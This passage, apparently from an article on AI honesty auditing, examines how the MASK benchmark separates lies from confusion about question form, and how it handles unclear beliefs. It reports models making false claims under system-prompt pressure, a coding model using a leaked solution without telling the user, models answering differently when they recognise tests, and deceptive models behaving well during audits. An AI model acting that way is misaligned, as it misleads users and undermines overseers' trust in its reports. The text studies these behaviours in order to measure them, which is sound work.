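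Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use. All but Gemma found most types of scenario much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher. The question may have made the model suspicious, so these answers don't show what it assumed while playing the role.

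A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it that it could stop role-playing, whereas the same message almost always ended roles assigned by MASK prompts. If an auditor compared Gemini's answers with and without the identity prompt, the claim to be Qwen would look like a lie, but Gemini may have believed it.

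### Matching the forms

To separate the effect of pressure from the effect of question form, an auditor can ask for short and long answers both with and without pressure. Take an invented audit of a phone shop's assistant. The statement is that a certain phone's battery loses a fifth of its capacity within a year, and the pressure is an instruction to protect sales. The model's confidence in the statement is:

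- 92% in a neutral short answer
- 70% in a neutral long answer
- 66% in a pressured long answer

Confidence falls by 26 points between the first figure and the last, but 22 of those points appear without any pressure, when the answer changes from short to long. The remaining 4-point drop, between the two long answers, could easily be random variation. An auditor who compares only the first and last figures may therefore conclude, without good evidence, that the assistant is playing down a fault it knows about.

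The full design also needs a pressured short answer. Here are two possible results for it:

| | Neutral | Pressured, result A | Pressured, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| **Long answer** | 70% | 66% | 66% |

The difference between the two neutral answers shows how much length affects stated confidence without pressure, and each neutral answer is the baseline for the pressured answer of the same length. In result A, pressure lowers confidence by 4 points in both short and long answers. In result B, it lowers confidence by 22 points in short answers and 4 in long ones. An auditor who compared the neutral long answer with the pressured short one would see 70% both times and miss the 22-point drop.

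MASK wouldn't record a lie in any of these cases, because the model's confidence in the statement is always above 50%. It would record a change from 52% to 48% as a lie, if that changed the model's answer from yes to no, but not a change from 92% to 55%. Measuring confidence lets an auditor find understatements that a yes-or-no comparison misses, but it also makes the result more sensitive to how the question is asked.

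The neutral and pressured prompts should contain the same information. In the voter-fraud example, the auditor could keep the press officer's role and the user's mention of the reports, and remove only the order to protect the man's reputation. Some pressure would remain, since a press officer's job is to defend a client. A third version could also remove the role, to show how much of the change depends on it.

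The auditor should also repeat every condition, score all answers by the same rule and record omissions separately. MASK counts only false statements, not deception by omission, although a sales assistant could easily mislead a customer that way.

Even a large effect of pressure in matched answers shows only that the incentive changed what the model said. To call the change a lie, the auditor also needs evidence that the neutral answer reflects a belief, that the model still held this belief under pressure, and that it intended the customer to accept the new statement.

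### When belief can't be established

If the neutral answers conflict, an auditor can report that the model made a false statement under pressure and that its belief is unknown. The evidence is not enough to classify the statement as honest or as a lie. If the answers conflict only between question forms, the auditor should say so and give the result for each form. According to the variance model, averaging over more forms may then provide a usable estimate of belief.

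The treatment of these cases can change the headline figure considerably. Suppose a model responds to 100 scenarios with 20 honest answers, 40 lies and 15 evasions, and has no consistent belief in the other 25. There are several ways to calculate its lying rate:

| Calculation | Lying rate |
|---|---|
| Lies among all scenarios | 40% |
| Leaving out scenarios with no consistent belief | 53% |
| Leaving out evasions as well | 67% |

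If the model made a definite statement in all 25 unclear scenarios, the true number of lies among the 100 could be from 40 to 65, even if every recorded lie is genuine. A good report would give this range and the numbers of evasions and unclear beliefs.

MASK's usual score includes all the scenarios. Scale Labs notes that this raises the honesty score of models whose beliefs are unclear, and the effect is especially large for small models. The last column of this table uses Ren and colleagues' results to calculate the lying rate among scenarios in which the model either stated its belief or lied:

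| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lying rate without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 27% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 45% | 34% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the usual honesty measure (87% against 73%), although Claude stated its belief more than three times as often. Claude looks more honest when the "neither" cases are excluded, but this comparison is also imperfect because it leaves out evasions, which aren't lies.

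Excluding unclear cases also changes which facts the audit covers. The remaining facts are ones the model answers consistently, and they are probably better known on average, so their lying rate may not apply to obscure facts. If developers used the ordinary score to choose between models, they could favour models that give vague or inconsistent answers to neutral questions.

Small differences in the rule also matter. Until March 2026, Inspect Evals treated a single unclear reply as a sign that the model had no belief, which was stricter than the original test. It also counted scenarios without a belief question against a model's accuracy. These two differences probably explain much of why GPT-4o's accuracy was 43.5% in an early run on 300 scenarios, compared with 78.6% in Ren and colleagues' results. GPT-4.1's honesty score was 58%, compared with 51% on the leaderboard. A stricter rule should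 raise the honesty score because it leaves more lies uncounted, but the two tests also used different scenarios.

### Honesty tests at AI companies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes results from MASK, an honesty test. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to the model's greater tendency to follow system prompts that ask for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model labelled the claims as false but rated the requests as low in harm.

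That reasoning is useful evidence of belief because it comes from the same conversation as the false statement, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that the model's answer to a neutral prompt also reflects what it believes in that conversation. It doesn't establish intent, since a model that writes a conspiracy theory on request may be treating it as fiction. The absence of such reasoning wouldn't show that the model was sincere, either. Smith and colleagues point out that future models may deceive people without writing down that they are doing it.

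Anthropic gives a sample size of 904 for a public set of 1,000 scenarios, and its description of the test doesn't explain the difference. If a model had an honesty rate of 90% on the 904, its rate on the full set could be anywhere from 81% to 91%, depending on the missing scenarios. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is clearer because it gives one score for all scenarios and another for only those in which the testers could identify the model's belief.

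Some of Anthropic's other tests don't require a belief question. In one, a coding model can find a leaked solution in its working files, and the test measures how often it uses the solution without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time. The record of the model's actions shows where the answer came from, so the result doesn't depend on how a confidence question is worded. This method works for what a model has done, but there is no such record for most of the facts it learned in training.

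*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to make models more honest by changing their internal activations while they write. The best version of the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. To interpret this gain, an auditor needs to know how the same change affects the model's answers to neutral questions. If it made those answers more hesitant, the score could rise without the model becoming more willing to state its beliefs under pressure.

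Auditors can also ask the model to admit that it lied. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its previous answer, its replies agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time, excluding evasions. This supports the labels, but a model's admissions may also depend on how it is asked. Smith and colleagues note that current models trained to lie often confess readily, but they don't expect more capable deceptive models to confess as readily.

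None of these published descriptions reports comparing neutral and pressured answers in matched short and long forms. MASK's related questions come closest, but they only filter out inconsistent beliefs, so it is unclear how much of any MASK score comes from differences in form.

A model could also score higher on honesty because it is better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These transcripts come from a different audit, but a model that recognises MASK's scenarios as tests might answer more honestly in them than in real use. If it doesn't recognise the neutral question as a test, MASK is also comparing an answer the model gave when it thought it was being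 tested with one it gave when it didn't.

### Using unstable reports

There is a good case for auditing what a model says even when nobody can establish what it believes. If a phone shop's AI assistant wrongly tells a customer that a battery will hold its capacity, and the customer acts on that answer, the customer loses out whether the model was lying or mistaken. An auditor can take answers in the form customers receive, compare them with the facts, and check whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

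In an honesty audit, a difference in stated confidence between answer formats is itself a finding. If short answers convey 92% confidence that a battery is faulty and long ones convey 70%, customers get different advice depending on how they ask. A company can fix that by changing the format, or by warning about the fault in every answer, without deciding which figure better reflects any belief the system has.

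Unstable confidence reports can also be useful for comparing models, as long as every model gets the same prompts. Smith and colleagues think MASK's labelling problems matter less for comparing overall lying rates than for identifying individual lies. This requires the errors to be similar across models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that some changes of form affected one model's confidence far more than another's, so a comparison can still favour the model whose answers suit the test.

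An auditor can't use this approach to determine how to correct the problem. Better information should help if the assistant doesn't know about the battery fault, but if it knows and conceals the fault to protect sales, the developer needs to change the assistant's instructions or training instead. An ordinary error is also unlikely to depend on who is watching, whereas a model that deceives strategically might behave well during the audit and mislead customers later.

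A MASK score also does not measure how well a model can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the honesty scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a social deception game, and does not claim a reliable link between the two. A model that rarely lies under the kinds of pressure MASK applies may still lie well when a game requires it.
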